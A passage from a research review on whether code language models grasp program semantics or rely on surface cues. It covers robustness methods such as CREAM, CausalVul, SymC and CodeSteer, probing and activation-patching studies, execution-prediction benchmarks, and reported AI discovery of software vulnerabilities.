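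Across 11 models, accuracy reached 90% under the ordinary rules but fell by as much as 40 to 60 points as the meanings changed and the programs became more complex. Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that models often rely on learned associations. But complexity may also have caused part of the largest drops. The typical human-written program had 19 lines, while the typical machine-generated one had 794 and much deeper nesting. On the hardest task, writing out every step of a program's execution, the best models reached only 35%.

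The swapped symbols test a different kind of memory than SWE-bench does. Remembering that `+` means addition is ordinary knowledge of a programming language, but a model makes a mistake if it keeps applying that knowledge after the rules have changed, much as it might keep relying on a misleading name.

### Remembering and understanding

A model can remember an answer and also be able to work it out. *Reason to Rote* (2025) shows this with models trained on arithmetic data that included some false sums, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. Early in training, by step 4,000, the models gave the correct answer to nearly all of these sums (5485 in this example), although they had never been shown it. They learned the false answers later, and still solved new sums almost perfectly.

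These were arithmetic problems, and a model may find the rule for a sum much easier to learn than the behaviour of a program. But the result means that recalling the answer to one problem isn't evidence that a model lacks the general skill. When GPT-5.2 reproduces a fix from Django, it may still be able to repair a similar bug in a project it has never seen. A tester could change the bug so that the remembered fix fails, then check whether the model finds the new fix.

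## Attempts to remove shortcuts

Stopping a model from using a suspected cue also tests whether that cue was doing harm. It probably was if the model then does better on code where the cue is absent or misleading. This inference is safe only if nothing else changed, but most methods also add training data, extra predictions or new information about the program. The model may also have replaced one surface pattern with another, even if it scores better on the kind of change the method was designed for. It therefore matters whether the gain carries over to changes that played no part in the design, and whether the model does worse on ordinary code.

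### Training on edited programs

Data augmentation means training a model on edited versions of its programs, in the hope that it learns to ignore whatever the edits change. Earlier studies had found that this restores much of the accuracy a model loses on edited code, but they used the same or closely related edits in training and testing. Risse and Böhme designed a procedure that separates the two:

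1. Train a detector on the original data and test it.
2. Apply one semantics-preserving edit to every test function and measure the loss.
3. Apply the same edit to every training function, retrain, and test on that edit again.
4. Test the retrained detector on each of the other edits.

They repeated this for 11 edits, such as renaming parameters, adding comments and inserting code that never runs, and averaged the results for six transformer detectors. VulDeePecker, the second dataset in the table, contains C and C++ samples, mainly with buffer and resource-management errors. All changes are in percentage points relative to the original score.

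| | Devign (accuracy) | VulDeePecker (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original training and test data | 65.7 | 87.2 |
| Edit in the test data only | −2.5 | −4.3 |
| Same edit in training and test data | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Different edits in training and test data | −3.2 | −5.9 |

Training on the same edit used in testing recovered about two-thirds of the lost performance, while training on a different edit made the drop larger. For example, copying code from the training set into a test function as a comment lowered the accuracy of VulBERTa, one of the six detectors. Training with such comments restored its accuracy, but training with other edits did not. The detectors had apparently learned to handle the particular edit they were trained on, rather than to ignore all edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged.

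The design may exaggerate this, because each retrained detector saw only edited functions. If every training function contains an added comment, the detector gets no practice with functions that lack one. Risse and Böhme also tried mixing edits on Devign, applying one of nine at random to each training function and a tenth to the test functions. This recovered part of the loss, so variety helps, but several of the edits resemble each other, and the tenth was not always a new kind of change. Retraining XDA on altered binaries similarly protected it well against familiar alterations and much less against new ones.

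### CREAM: giving names less weight

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, tried to keep the useful information in names while making them less misleading. Their method, CREAM, uses one model to score each possible answer from three versions of a program: the code without its identifiers, the complete code, and the identifiers alone. The model trains on all three. When it meets new code, CREAM combines the scores:

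final score = without names + complete code + (1 − α) × names alone

In one of the paper's examples, a conventional model correctly named a sorting function `sort`, but named it `open` after the variable `arr` was renamed `f`, possibly because `f` often stands for a file. Suppose the three scores are 2, 1 and 0 for `sort`, and 0.5, 1.5 and 2 for `open`. A plain sum gives `open` the higher total, 4 to 3. Setting α to 0.6 reduces the last score to 40% of its value, which gives `sort` the higher total, 3 to 2.8. The paper set α between 0.4 and 0.8, depending on the dataset.

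Gao and colleagues call this counterfactual inference, because the names-alone score estimates what the model would answer if it had nothing else to go on. They tested it on programs whose identifiers they had replaced with random ones from the same dataset. These are the results for CodeBERT, without and with CREAM:

| Task | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Function naming (F1) | 40.8 → 40.5 | 17.9 → 26.1 |
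| Defect detection (accuracy) | 63.5 → 64.1 | 57.2 → 62.0 |
| Classifying programs by purpose (accuracy) | 98.0 → 98.3 | 95.8 → 97.6 |

CREAM can't restore the information in the original names, so these gains must come from better use of the code or less attention to false names. That supports the view that names had been misleading the model.

However, the counterfactual step accounted for less than half of the gain. With α = 0, which leaves the names-alone score at full weight, accuracy on defect detection with random names was already 61.3%. In the PHP part of the function-naming test, F1 rose from 23.4 to 31.3 without the step and to 35.8 with it. Training on code without names seems to have mattered more. When Gao and colleagues left it out, accuracy at classifying programs with random names fell to 89.9%, below CodeBERT's score without CREAM. They acknowledge that they did not compare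 CREAM with simpler ways of averaging several predictions.

### CausalVul: averaging over the cue

Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, first looked for names that detectors use as cues. Random renaming had little effect on the Devign dataset, where CodeBERT's F1 score stayed at 0.61. The score fell to 0.52 when they gave vulnerable functions variable names that were common in harmless training functions and absent from vulnerable ones, and did the reverse for harmless functions. In one function with a memory leak, renaming `s`, `nbits` and `inverse` to `out1`, `dst0` and `out0` lowered CodeBERT's estimated probability of a flaw from 0.95 to 0.23.

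Rahman and colleagues inserted calls to library functions typical of the opposite class behind a condition that is never true. This lowered UniXcoder's F1 score on Devign from 0.63 to 0.34, while inserting random code that never runs lowered it only to 0.62. Testing with random changes can therefore miss a cue that targeted changes reveal.

Their remedy, CausalVul, uses do-calculus, a set of rules for working out the effect of an intervention from data in which nobody intervened. Suppose that junior developers often use the name `myvar` and also write more vulnerable code. The name then predicts vulnerability without causing it. One can remove this influence by averaging over the names:

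P(vulnerable | do(code)) = Σₘ P(vulnerable | code, m) × P(m)

Here m is the naming cue, and "do" means setting the code directly, regardless of who would normally write it. Suppose 20% of functions use `myvar`, and the model rates a piece of code 90% likely to be vulnerable with that name and 40% likely without it. The adjusted estimate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, whichever name the function contains.

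A neural network doesn't store names separately from the rest of the code, so CausalVul approximates the sum by pairing each function with a second one. The classifier receives the first function's last-layer representation and the second's early-layer representation, since early layers tend to hold simpler features. During training, the second function has the same label as the first and shares its suspicious names or calls, which encourages the classifier to rely on the second representation for them. To classify new code, CausalVul pairs it with 40 random training functions and averages the predictions. However, the first representation still contains names, and the classifier isn't guaranteed to ignore them.

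CausalVul raised CodeBERT's F1 score from 0.52 to 0.58 when Devign code had misleading variable names. With misleading calls, the best of CausalVul's three variants raised UniXcoder's score from 0.35 to 0.57. GraphCodeBERT's results with misleading calls were less consistent. Its score was 0.47 without CausalVul and 0.35, 0.39 and 0.52 with the three variants. On ordinary code, most variants raised F1 scores by up to 0.05.

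Rahman and colleagues also trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on the other, a shift they had not designed the method for. They report improvements of up to 200%, but from very low starting points. UniXcoder trained on BigVul went from 0.07 to 0.21 on Devign, where flagging every function would score about 0.65. Much of that gain could come from flagging more functions. Detectors trained on Devign scored between 0.10 and 0.13 on BigVul, where flagging every function would score about 0.11. Risse and Böhme add that nobody had tested CausalVul on semantics-preserving edits it was not trained for.

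### VISION: pairs with opposite labels

If two functions are nearly identical but only one is vulnerable, a model can't use most surface patterns to tell them apart. *VISION* (Egea, Halder and Dutta, 2025) created such pairs by asking GPT-4o mini to change functions from PrimeVul just enough to reverse their labels, which covered one kind of flaw, improper input validation. In one harmless function, a call passes the fixed value `NULL`. The edited version adds a parameter named `user_input` and passes it to the same call without checking it. *VISION* then trained the graph network Devign on different mixtures of original and edited functions.

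Egea and colleagues report that a network trained only on original functions reached 51.8% accuracy, while one trained on a mixture of 60% original and 40% edited functions reached 97.8%. They tested both on original functions and their edited counterparts, not on real patches or other projects.

The way they built the dataset makes the gain hard to interpret. Only 429 of the original functions were vulnerable, compared with 13,349 harmless ones, so almost all the vulnerable functions in the final dataset are GPT-4o mini's work:

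| | Original | Edited by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 13,349 | 429 |
| Vulnerable | 429 | 13,349 |

A detector that relied only on recognising the edits, not on any understanding of security, would judge 13,349 of the 13,778 pairs correctly (96.9%). It would reverse the other 3.1%, in which the original was the vulnerable version. The network trained on equal shares of original and edited functions came close to this pattern, judging 95.8% of pairs correctly and reversing 3.8%.

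Recognising edits explains only part of the result. Egea and colleagues repeated examples from the rarer groups during training, which made an edit a less reliable sign of a flaw, and the network with 97.8% accuracy reversed no pairs. But that network could also have memorised the few hundred repeated functions and recognised edits in the rest, much as Puli and colleagues' model memorised its exceptions. The starting score was low partly because of the test. Nearly all the vulnerable functions in the test were edited versions unlike anything in the training data of the network trained on originals, which found only 3.6% of them.

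Real patches are a harder test. Risse and Böhme trained detectors on real pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, and the detectors reached about 60% accuracy on new pairs. On the ordinary Devign test, their accuracy averaged 55.9%, almost ten points lower than after ordinary training. Training on paired data can therefore considerably reduce accuracy on ordinary code.

### SymC: reordering built into the network

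Instead of showing a network many edited programs, designers can build it so that certain edits cannot affect its answer. Pei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics*, did this for the order of instructions. Consider:

```
x = 2;
y = 4;
z = x + y;
```

The first two lines can change places without affecting the result, but the third must come last. A program dependence graph records such constraints. It has an edge from one statement to another if the second uses a value from the first, or if the first controls whether the second runs. Here, edges lead from `x` and `y` to `z`, but none connects `x` and `y`.

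Their network, SymC, is a transformer that uses distances in this graph instead of positions in the text. The weight that unit i gives to unit j is proportional to

exp((qᵢ·kⱼ + gᵢⱼ) / √d)

where q and k are the query and key, d is their length, and gᵢⱼ is the distance in the graph. Swapping the first two lines leaves these distances unchanged, so their vectors swap places but keep the same values. The network then averages all the vectors, and an average does not depend on order. Its answer is therefore the same by construction, whatever it learned in training.

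Reordering statements changed 18% of Code Llama's answers and 43% of GPT-4's when the models had to name functions. But it hardly affected their F1 scores, which went from 31.7 to 31.4 for Code Llama and from 30.3 to 30.7 for GPT-4, so statement order was not a very harmful cue for these models. Reordering did more damage to PalmTree, a pretrained model of machine instructions. Its F1 score for predicting the types of a function's arguments fell from 0.59 to 0.41, while SymC scored 0.88 both before and after reordering.

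SymC outperformed PalmTree by 33.8% on compiler optimisations and obfuscations that had appeared in training, and by 30.7% on ones that had not. The obfuscations included control-flow flattening, which changes code far more than reordering instructions does. SymC was already well ahead on unmodified code, so these margins don't show that its performance fell less than PalmTree's when the code changed.

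A comparison between versions of SymC is more informative. Pei and colleagues trained one version with ordinary text positions and another with no information about order. The full SymC outperformed the first by 36.4% and the second by 14.5% at predicting which region of memory an instruction uses. The version without order thus did better than the one with text order, which suggests that text order was a harmful cue in this task. SymC's dependence graph then added useful information.

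SymC's guarantee covers only reorderings that preserve the dependence graph, not added or deleted code. Code Llama beat SymC by 10% on source-code edits that SymC had not seen, such as renaming and changing one kind of loop to another. Code Llama is about 100 times larger and had trained on far more text and code, which helps in naming functions. SymC must also build a graph for every program. Its analysis treats any two statements that access memory as dependent, so it misses some harmless reorderings.

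### Learning from execution

All these methods use the text or structure of a program. A model can also train on records of what programs do when they run. Pei, Xuan and colleagues (2020), in *Trex*, used this approach to compare functions in machine code. Take these two fragments:

```
mov eax, 2            mov eax, 2
lea ecx, [eax+4]      lea ecx, [eax+eax*2]
```

Both fragments put 6 into `ecx`, the left one by adding 2 and 4, the right one by adding 2 and 2 × 2. A model given only the instructions might match the fragments for the wrong reason, namely that they share most of their tokens.

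To collect the values, Trex runs each function by itself, starting with random contents in the registers and memory, and records the instructions alongside the values they produce. These records, called micro-traces, correctly show what individual instructions do, but they are a poor basis for comparing functions directly. Random inputs often fail a function's checks, and two unrelated functions may then run similar error-handling code. In pretraining, Trex hides random instructions and values in the micro-traces, and the network predicts them from the rest. To predict a hidden value such as the 6 in `ecx` reliably, the network has to learn something about addition. Fine-tuning then trains it to match functions from their instructions alone, so it needs no traces for new code.

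In tests on about 1.5 million functions, Trex outperformed earlier systems by 7.8% across processor types, 7.2% across optimisation levels and 14.3% across obfuscations. Its designers also used it to find 16 known vulnerabilities in router, camera and solar-panel firmware where nobody had reported them. Pretraining improved accuracy by 15.7% over a version of Trex without it. That gain includes whatever the network learned from predicting hidden instructions, which XDA did without traces.

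In later tests, Trex was more robust than most models to Uhm and colleagues' small code rewrites, but Fan and colleagues found that it performed much worse on firmware and obfuscated code than on standard software.

Language models can learn from execution in a similar way. Meta's Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, was trained partly on records of how variables in Python programs change from line to line. This direct practice in predicting execution should improve its predictions of outputs, but may not reduce its reliance on names in other tasks. *Do Code Semantics Help?* (2025) tested adding trace information to the fine-tuning data and prompts of code models and, contrary to earlier work, found limited benefit in both cases. One possible reason is that a trace covers a single run, whereas judging a function often requires considering untested inputs.

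### Steering attention while a model answers

Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, left the model's weights alone and changed how it distributes attention while writing an answer. Their method, CodeSteer, first analyses the program to find statements that depend on the input and also affect the output. It adds the conditions that control those statements and gives all the corresponding tokens a relevance p. In about a quarter of the attention heads in some of the later layers, it then changes each attention weight A to

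A′ = A × (p + ε)^β / (sum of the same product over all tokens)

where β sets the strength and ε is a tiny constant. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to code that never runs and 40% to a relevant line, and their relevances are 0.1 and 0.9. With β = 1 and ε ignored, the products are 0.06 and 0.36, so the relevant line now gets 86% of the attention.

Rong and colleagues tested four small open models from 2024 or earlier on Java programs. The models had to judge whether a statement about a program's result was true or false. The researchers obfuscated the programs by renaming, inserting code that never runs, flattening the control flow and routing calls through extra functions. For comparison, they told the models in the prompt which parts of the code were relevant. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the first attempt.

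| Benchmark and model | Original | Obfuscated | With prompt | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X: Qwen2.5-7B | 76.5 | 64.0 | 73.0 | 77.4 |
| HumanEval-X: DeepSeek-6.7B | 77.7 | 68.3 | 65.9 | 74.9 |
| HumanEval-X: Qwen2.5-14B | 94.6 | 85.3 | 86.8 | 93.5 |
| HumanEval-X: DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.3 | 80.2 | 68.0 | 87.3 |
| CruxEval-X: Qwen2.5-7B | 83.1 | 71.4 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| CruxEval-X: DeepSeek-6.7B | 79.0 | 66.9 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
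| CruxEval-X: Qwen2.5-14B | 92.1 | 86.5 | 89.4 | 91.1 |
| CruxEval-X: DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 91.6 | 81.1 | 79.7 | 86.2 |

Steering helped in all eight rows and recovered more than two-thirds of the loss in six of them. It left the weights unchanged, so the models must already have been able to answer many of the questions they got wrong on obfuscated code.

Part of the gain from steering may have little to do with shortcuts. Renaming alone lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on HumanEval-X from 76.5% to 40.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing on true-or-false questions. Malformed output was much more common among wrong answers than among right ones, so steering may have helped partly by getting the model to give a usable answer. On obfuscated code, 76% of correct answers included written reasoning with steering, compared with 71% without it. Rong and colleagues did not report the effect of steering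 on the original programs. If it helps there too, it may improve reasoning in general rather than specifically counter obfuscation.

They did test Qwen2.5-7B on four kinds of obfuscation that had played no part in the design:

| New obfuscation | Obfuscated | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Always-true condition with a decoy branch | 63.8 | 71.3 |
| Rewritten loop | 67.5 | 74.6 |
| Rewritten arithmetic or logic | 67.2 | 67.1 |
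| Reversed condition with swapped branches | 71.1 | 70.8 |

Steering can point a model to the right statement, but it doesn't help the model work out an unfamiliar expression such as `(a^b)+2*(a&b)`, which equals `a+b`. The test used only 320 questions in total, so each of the two gains amounts to about six questions. On contest programs of 300 to 600 lines, obfuscation lowered the same model's score from 36.0% to 33.9%, and steering raised it to 35.8%, but the analysis tool could process only 152 of the 820 programs.

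### Unfamiliar changes and ordinary code

The studies use different tasks and models, so their gains are not directly comparable. The table instead shows how each method performed on changes it was not designed to handle and on unaltered code.

| Method | Changes it was designed for | Other changes | Ordinary code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation with one edit | that edit | slightly worse than no augmentation | not measured |
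| CREAM | random names | names chosen by an attacker do about half as much damage | almost no change on average |
| CausalVul | misleading names and calls | better on a new dataset, but still very poor | slightly better |
| VISION | edits by GPT-4o mini | not tested | not tested separately |
| SymC | reordered instructions | well ahead of PalmTree, behind Code Llama | well ahead of PalmTree |
| Trex | new processors, compiler settings and obfuscations | good on small rewrites, weaker on firmware | strong |
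| CodeSteer | four obfuscations | helps with two of four | not measured |

Gains mostly carried over to a new kind of code change when it was closely related to the earlier one. CREAM trains on code without names, and the attacks in its second test also changed only names. The decoy branch that CodeSteer handled well resembles the inserted code in its original tests. SymC is the clearest exception. It kept its lead under obfuscations unrelated to reordering, but it already led on unchanged code.

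Performance on ordinary code fell only slightly where researchers measured it, except after training on patch pairs. Averages can hide larger losses, though. In the function-naming test with original names, CREAM lowered CodeBERT's F1 score from 29.6 to 27.1 for JavaScript and from 32.0 to 30.5 for Ruby. These were two of the three languages with the least training data, and the original names may have been especially useful there because the model had fewer examples from which to learn what the code does.

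## Internal representations and the performance of current models

Changing a program and checking the model's answer can show that the model fails, but not what it computed. A model might track a variable correctly through a loop and still answer wrongly, or answer correctly without tracking anything. Researchers therefore also look for evidence inside the network. Recent models' results on hard tasks are further evidence, because some of these tasks can rarely be solved using surface patterns alone.

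### Probing

When a transformer reads a program, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To probe a model, a researcher records the activations for many programs and labels each recording with a fact about the program, such as the current value of `x`. The researcher trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict this fact from the activations alone. If the probe predicts the fact correctly for new programs, the activations contain information about it.

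But the probe itself may have computed the value. If the activations store only the text `x = 2; x = x + 3`, a powerful enough probe could learn to add the numbers and output 5, even if the model never did. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare them with classifiers that read only the program's text. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) adds another control by retraining each probe on randomly shuffled labels. A probe that still scores well must be memorising. However, shuffled labels follow no rule, so this control can't detect a probe that has learned to run the stored program.

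### A robot in a grid

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) presents a control for this problem. Its model is now of historical interest, because it was small and was trained only on Karel, a toy language for teaching beginners to program by moving a robot around a grid.

A transformer with 350 million parameters was trained on 500,000 programs. Each program had six to ten commands, chosen from five: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker, and pick up a marker. There were no loops or conditions. Before each program, the training text showed five starting grids and the five final grids it produced from them. The model was trained only to predict the next token and never saw the intermediate grids. By the end of training, it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

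The probes had to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle at each step of the program the model was writing. Their scores rose with the model's success. In the first half of training, the model wrote repetitive programs, and about 10% of them were correct. In the next quarter, the programs became varied and the probes' scores were lowest. In the last quarter, the share of correct programs rose from 25% to over 90%, and the probes' scores rose steadily.

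Jin and Rinard tested whether the probes were running the programs themselves by changing what the commands meant. Under the "flip" rules, left and right turns swapped meanings. Under the "adversarial" rules, every command did something different; for example, `turnRight` moved the robot forward. They worked out the states the robot would have passed through under the new rules, then trained new probes to read those states from the original activations. If the activations held only the starting grid and a list of commands, a probe should learn the new rules as easily as the old ones. The table gives the geometric mean of the accuracies for the three facts, in per cent.

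| Probe | Original rules | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe scored lower under the new rules, so the activations held information specific to what the commands actually did. The drop with the flip rules was bound to be small, because a probe can often work out the new path by mirroring the real one. But the most powerful probe reached 76.1% under the adversarial rules, which the model had never encountered, so some of its original score may also reflect the probe's own computation.

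Jin and Rinard also tested whether the model had stored states from its training data. The training programs had at least six commands, so the data never showed the robot's state after five or fewer. The most powerful probe read the robot's direction correctly 87% to 89% of the time after those early commands, at least as well as after most later ones.

Vasson and colleagues tested whether their probes for variables' roles detect when an edit to natural code removes the role. For example, changing `best = max(best, latest)` to `best = latest` makes `best` hold the newest value instead of the highest so far. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81% to 88% of pairs, compared with 75% for a classifier that read only the code's text. However, they still assigned the old role to about 70% of the edited variables, because the scores fell but stayed above the threshold.

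Neither study's probes show that a model uses the information they detect. When Vasson and colleagues pushed a model's activations towards a role while it wrote code, the role often changed, but the code often stopped working. Among programs that still passed their tests, these pushes had no clear advantage over random ones.

### Copying activations between runs

A causal test changes a model's activations and checks whether its answer changes with them. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) compares this to debugging. A programmer runs a program on two inputs, pauses both runs at the same point, copies one variable's value from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If the first run now produces the second run's output, that variable controls the output. Researchers do the same with activations in a neural network, and call it activation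 patching or an interchange intervention.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, used this method on a small transformer that they had trained to follow chains of assignments. Their programs had 17 lines, but a shorter one shows the task:

```
a = 7
b = a
k = 2
j = k
w = j
#w:
```

The correct answer for the last line is 2, the value of `w`. Early in training, the model output digits roughly at random and was right 12% of the time. It then learned to answer with a number from the first or second line, which raised its accuracy to 56% because the longer chains tended to start there. It learned to follow the chain only later, and finished with over 99.9% accuracy on new programs.

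Wu and colleagues then ran the model on a second copy of each program with a different starting number, for example `k = 5`, and copied activations from that run into the first. When the chain began after the second line, copying the activations at the right-hand side of an assignment in the chain could switch the answer to 5. This shows that the number was passed from one assignment to the next. They also isolated the parts of the activations that represented numbers and those that represented variable names. Swapping only the number parts changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name parts did so in 87%.

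However, the fully trained model usually still used the early shortcut when the answer was on the first line, sending it straight to the end of the program without following the chain. A network can therefore reach near-perfect accuracy while keeping a shortcut for the cases where it works and adding a general method for the others.

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) found two methods in models trained to follow objects through a series of rearrangements. Some models combined the rearrangements in groups, much as in Liu and colleagues' parallel construction. Others used an accurate method that includes a simple but valid cue. They first ruled out some final positions by parity, that is, by whether an odd or even number of swaps would produce them, and then combined the rearrangements.

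Names can also have a legitimate role in such a mechanism. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes how one small network tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a piece of text. One attention head attaches the name `current` to the value when the program assigns it, and another head later uses the name to find that value again. This works whatever the name means in English.

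The meaning of a name or comment can interfere with how ordinary language models read code. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, wrote 45 short Python functions and changed a word or two in each so that a name or comment contradicted the code. For example, they changed "even" to "odd" while the code still tested for even numbers. In other versions, they changed the code and kept the words. Four open models with seven or eight billion parameters predicted outputs with 73% to 89% accuracy when words and code agreed and 33% to 64% when they conflicted. For some models, almost half of the answers matched the misleading name or comment.

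Abdelsalam and colleagues then copied activations between the matching and conflicting versions. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change in the model's preference and 1 means a complete shift to the other version's answer. Copying the changed words' activations at around layer 2 had an effect of about 1, but this is almost the same as editing the prompt. Copying the last token's activations near the final layer also had an effect of about 1, since by then they nearly contain the answer.

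The tokens in between are more informative. At around layers 10 and 11, copying the activations of a single unchanged token, such as the `0` in a test for even numbers, often moved the preference about halfway. The false word had changed how the model represented correct code, and this affected the answer. The halfway figure excludes tokens with an effect below 0.3, and the researchers kept only examples that created a conflict for at least one model, so the numbers are not typical of everyday code.

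Patching activations in one place at a time can also miss effects that depend on two places together. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026), patching both places made a predicted interaction more than ten times as visible in 171 of 185 runs.

### Information that a model does not use

A probe can find the correct answer in a model even when the model outputs the wrong one. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, illustrate this with a model that must choose between 0 and 1. Its score for 0 is always 0, and its score for 1 is −1 when 1 is correct and −2 when it is not. The model therefore always picks 0, but anyone who knows this pattern can work out the correct answer from its score for 1.

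In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for a gap between the layer where a probe can first read the answer and the layer where the model can use it. They tested 16 open models on short Python programs with single-digit answers. At each layer, they used a linear probe to predict the answer from the model's activations. They also copied the same activations into a second run, whose prompt contained the question but no program, and ran the remaining layers. If the model then favoured the right digit, the information was in a form it could use. In their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the information became usable an average of 10.7 layers after the probe was first right, or 38% of the network's depth.

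A probe's first correct reading might be luck. If a probe picked one of ten digits at random, independently at each of five layers, it would be right at least once 41% of the time. But the main findings held when Chen and colleagues required correct readings at two or three layers in a row.

The gap between readable and usable answers helps explain some failures. When a program called one function, the model reached a usable answer and kept it in 61.1% of cases. When the calls were three levels deep, it did so in only 2.5%, although the probe could first read the answer at about the same layer. In some cases across the six types of program, the answer was readable but never became usable, and the model had no clear choice. Copying the early activations into the last few layers corrected 22% to 38% of these cases. In other cases, a usable answer formed but later layers overwrote it, and restoring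 it corrected almost half of them. The models had to answer immediately, so the results provide little evidence about models that write out their reasoning.

### Predicting what programs do

Written reasoning makes a large difference to execution prediction. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested models on 400 cases, mostly from hard programming-contest problems, without letting them run any code. Each program had one input that led to a shorter run and one that led to a longer run. For the longer run, the models also had to give the exact values of several variables partway through a loop and just after it. These are the percentages of correct answers:

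| Model and reasoning setting | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
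| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The benchmark does not include OpenAI's GPT-6 models, so the best current scores may be higher.

Surface patterns probably don't explain the top scores. One program counts certain substrings of a 1,002-character input and prints 251502, a number that no variable name could suggest. The benchmark's designers also prepared their own inputs, so remembering a published output would not help much. But a model might recognise the contest problem and solve it by a method it already knows, without tracing the given program. The values inside a loop are harder to get this way, and GPT-5.6 Sol still gave them correctly about two-thirds of the time.

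The lower scores on longer runs and variable values have several possible causes. A new input can change the path through the program and the length of the answer, and questions about variables require a different answer format. Some programs were nearly impossible for every model. The best model answered 6 of 120 questions correctly on a routine from a library for analysing networks.

*CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also found that correct outputs can accompany wrong intermediate values. Without a prompt to reason step by step, OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly predicted every output of every version of the program in 84.6% of problems, but it answered only 19.0% of questions about intermediate values correctly. With such a prompt, it answered 64.9% of the intermediate questions correctly. These questions were deliberately difficult, so the gap does not prove that the model reached the outputs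 by a shortcut. Models also tended to do best on code written by models from their own family. Because the programs for each problem were equivalent, this suggests that familiar style helps.

Models vary widely in how long they can keep track of changes. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) gave ten models five documents, each describing 1,000 room swaps. Three models solved all five by reasoning alone, while five solved at most one. Following these descriptions requires the same careful updating as following a program. Neither this test nor the contest benchmark replaced helpful names with misleading ones.

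In practice, a model often doesn't need to predict a program's output, because it can run the program. The interpreter returns the same result whatever the variables are called, so a coding agent can correct a mistake caused by a misleading name. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment with rare programming languages, being able to run and revise code raised GPT-5.4's scores from low to nearly perfect. Running the code helps less when the program won't run by itself or the error appears only on an input that nobody has tried.

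Predicting execution and working as an agent are partly separate skills. Training on records of execution raised an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model from 44.6% to 73.9% on CruxEval, but left its SWE-bench Verified score at about 18%.

### New flaws in real software

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. These flaws affected every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic and its partners later brought the total to more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*.

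Anthropic published technical details for only some of the flaws that developers had already fixed, so outsiders can't check most of the flaws it counted. The fixed flaws are the best evidence. According to a passage from Anthropic's report reproduced in *Claude Mythos & Cybersecurity* (2026), the oldest flaw the company had found by April was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The OpenBSD project has since patched the bug, which is stronger confirmation than a model's own output.

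A model cannot have memorised the description of a flaw that nobody had described. Even if the developers did not know of a flaw, someone else might have mentioned it in public, but this is improbable for thousands of flaws. For a flaw that is already public, however, the patch is itself a guide to finding it, as Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*.

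A model may remember the code around a flaw even when the flaw is new. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), 64% of GLM-5.3's reasoning records included a statement that it recalled a project's original code, but none of its final messages did. The other models' reasoning was hidden, so the near-absence of such statements in their messages is only weak evidence that they did not recall the code. Remembering a project could help a model decide where to look, as it seemed to in Chen and colleagues' tests of agents on renamed projects.

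A surface pattern can also lead to a real discovery. A tool that flagged every call to `strcpy` would sometimes find an unknown flaw, even though it never checked whether the string fits in the destination buffer. Exploits are better evidence that a model understands program semantics, because an exploit works only if the program behaves as the attacker needs. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview developed many exploits, but an agent can also arrive at one by running the program repeatedly and adjusting its input.

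Repeated attempts make discoveries a poor measure of reliability. Suppose a model notices a given flaw in only 2% of attempts. After 100 independent attempts, it has an 87% chance of having found it:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

It will also raise many false alarms, but if a real flaw makes the program crash on a suitable input, running the program can filter out most of them. This may help explain how language models find real flaws despite their near-chance precision in Shahriar and colleagues' test.

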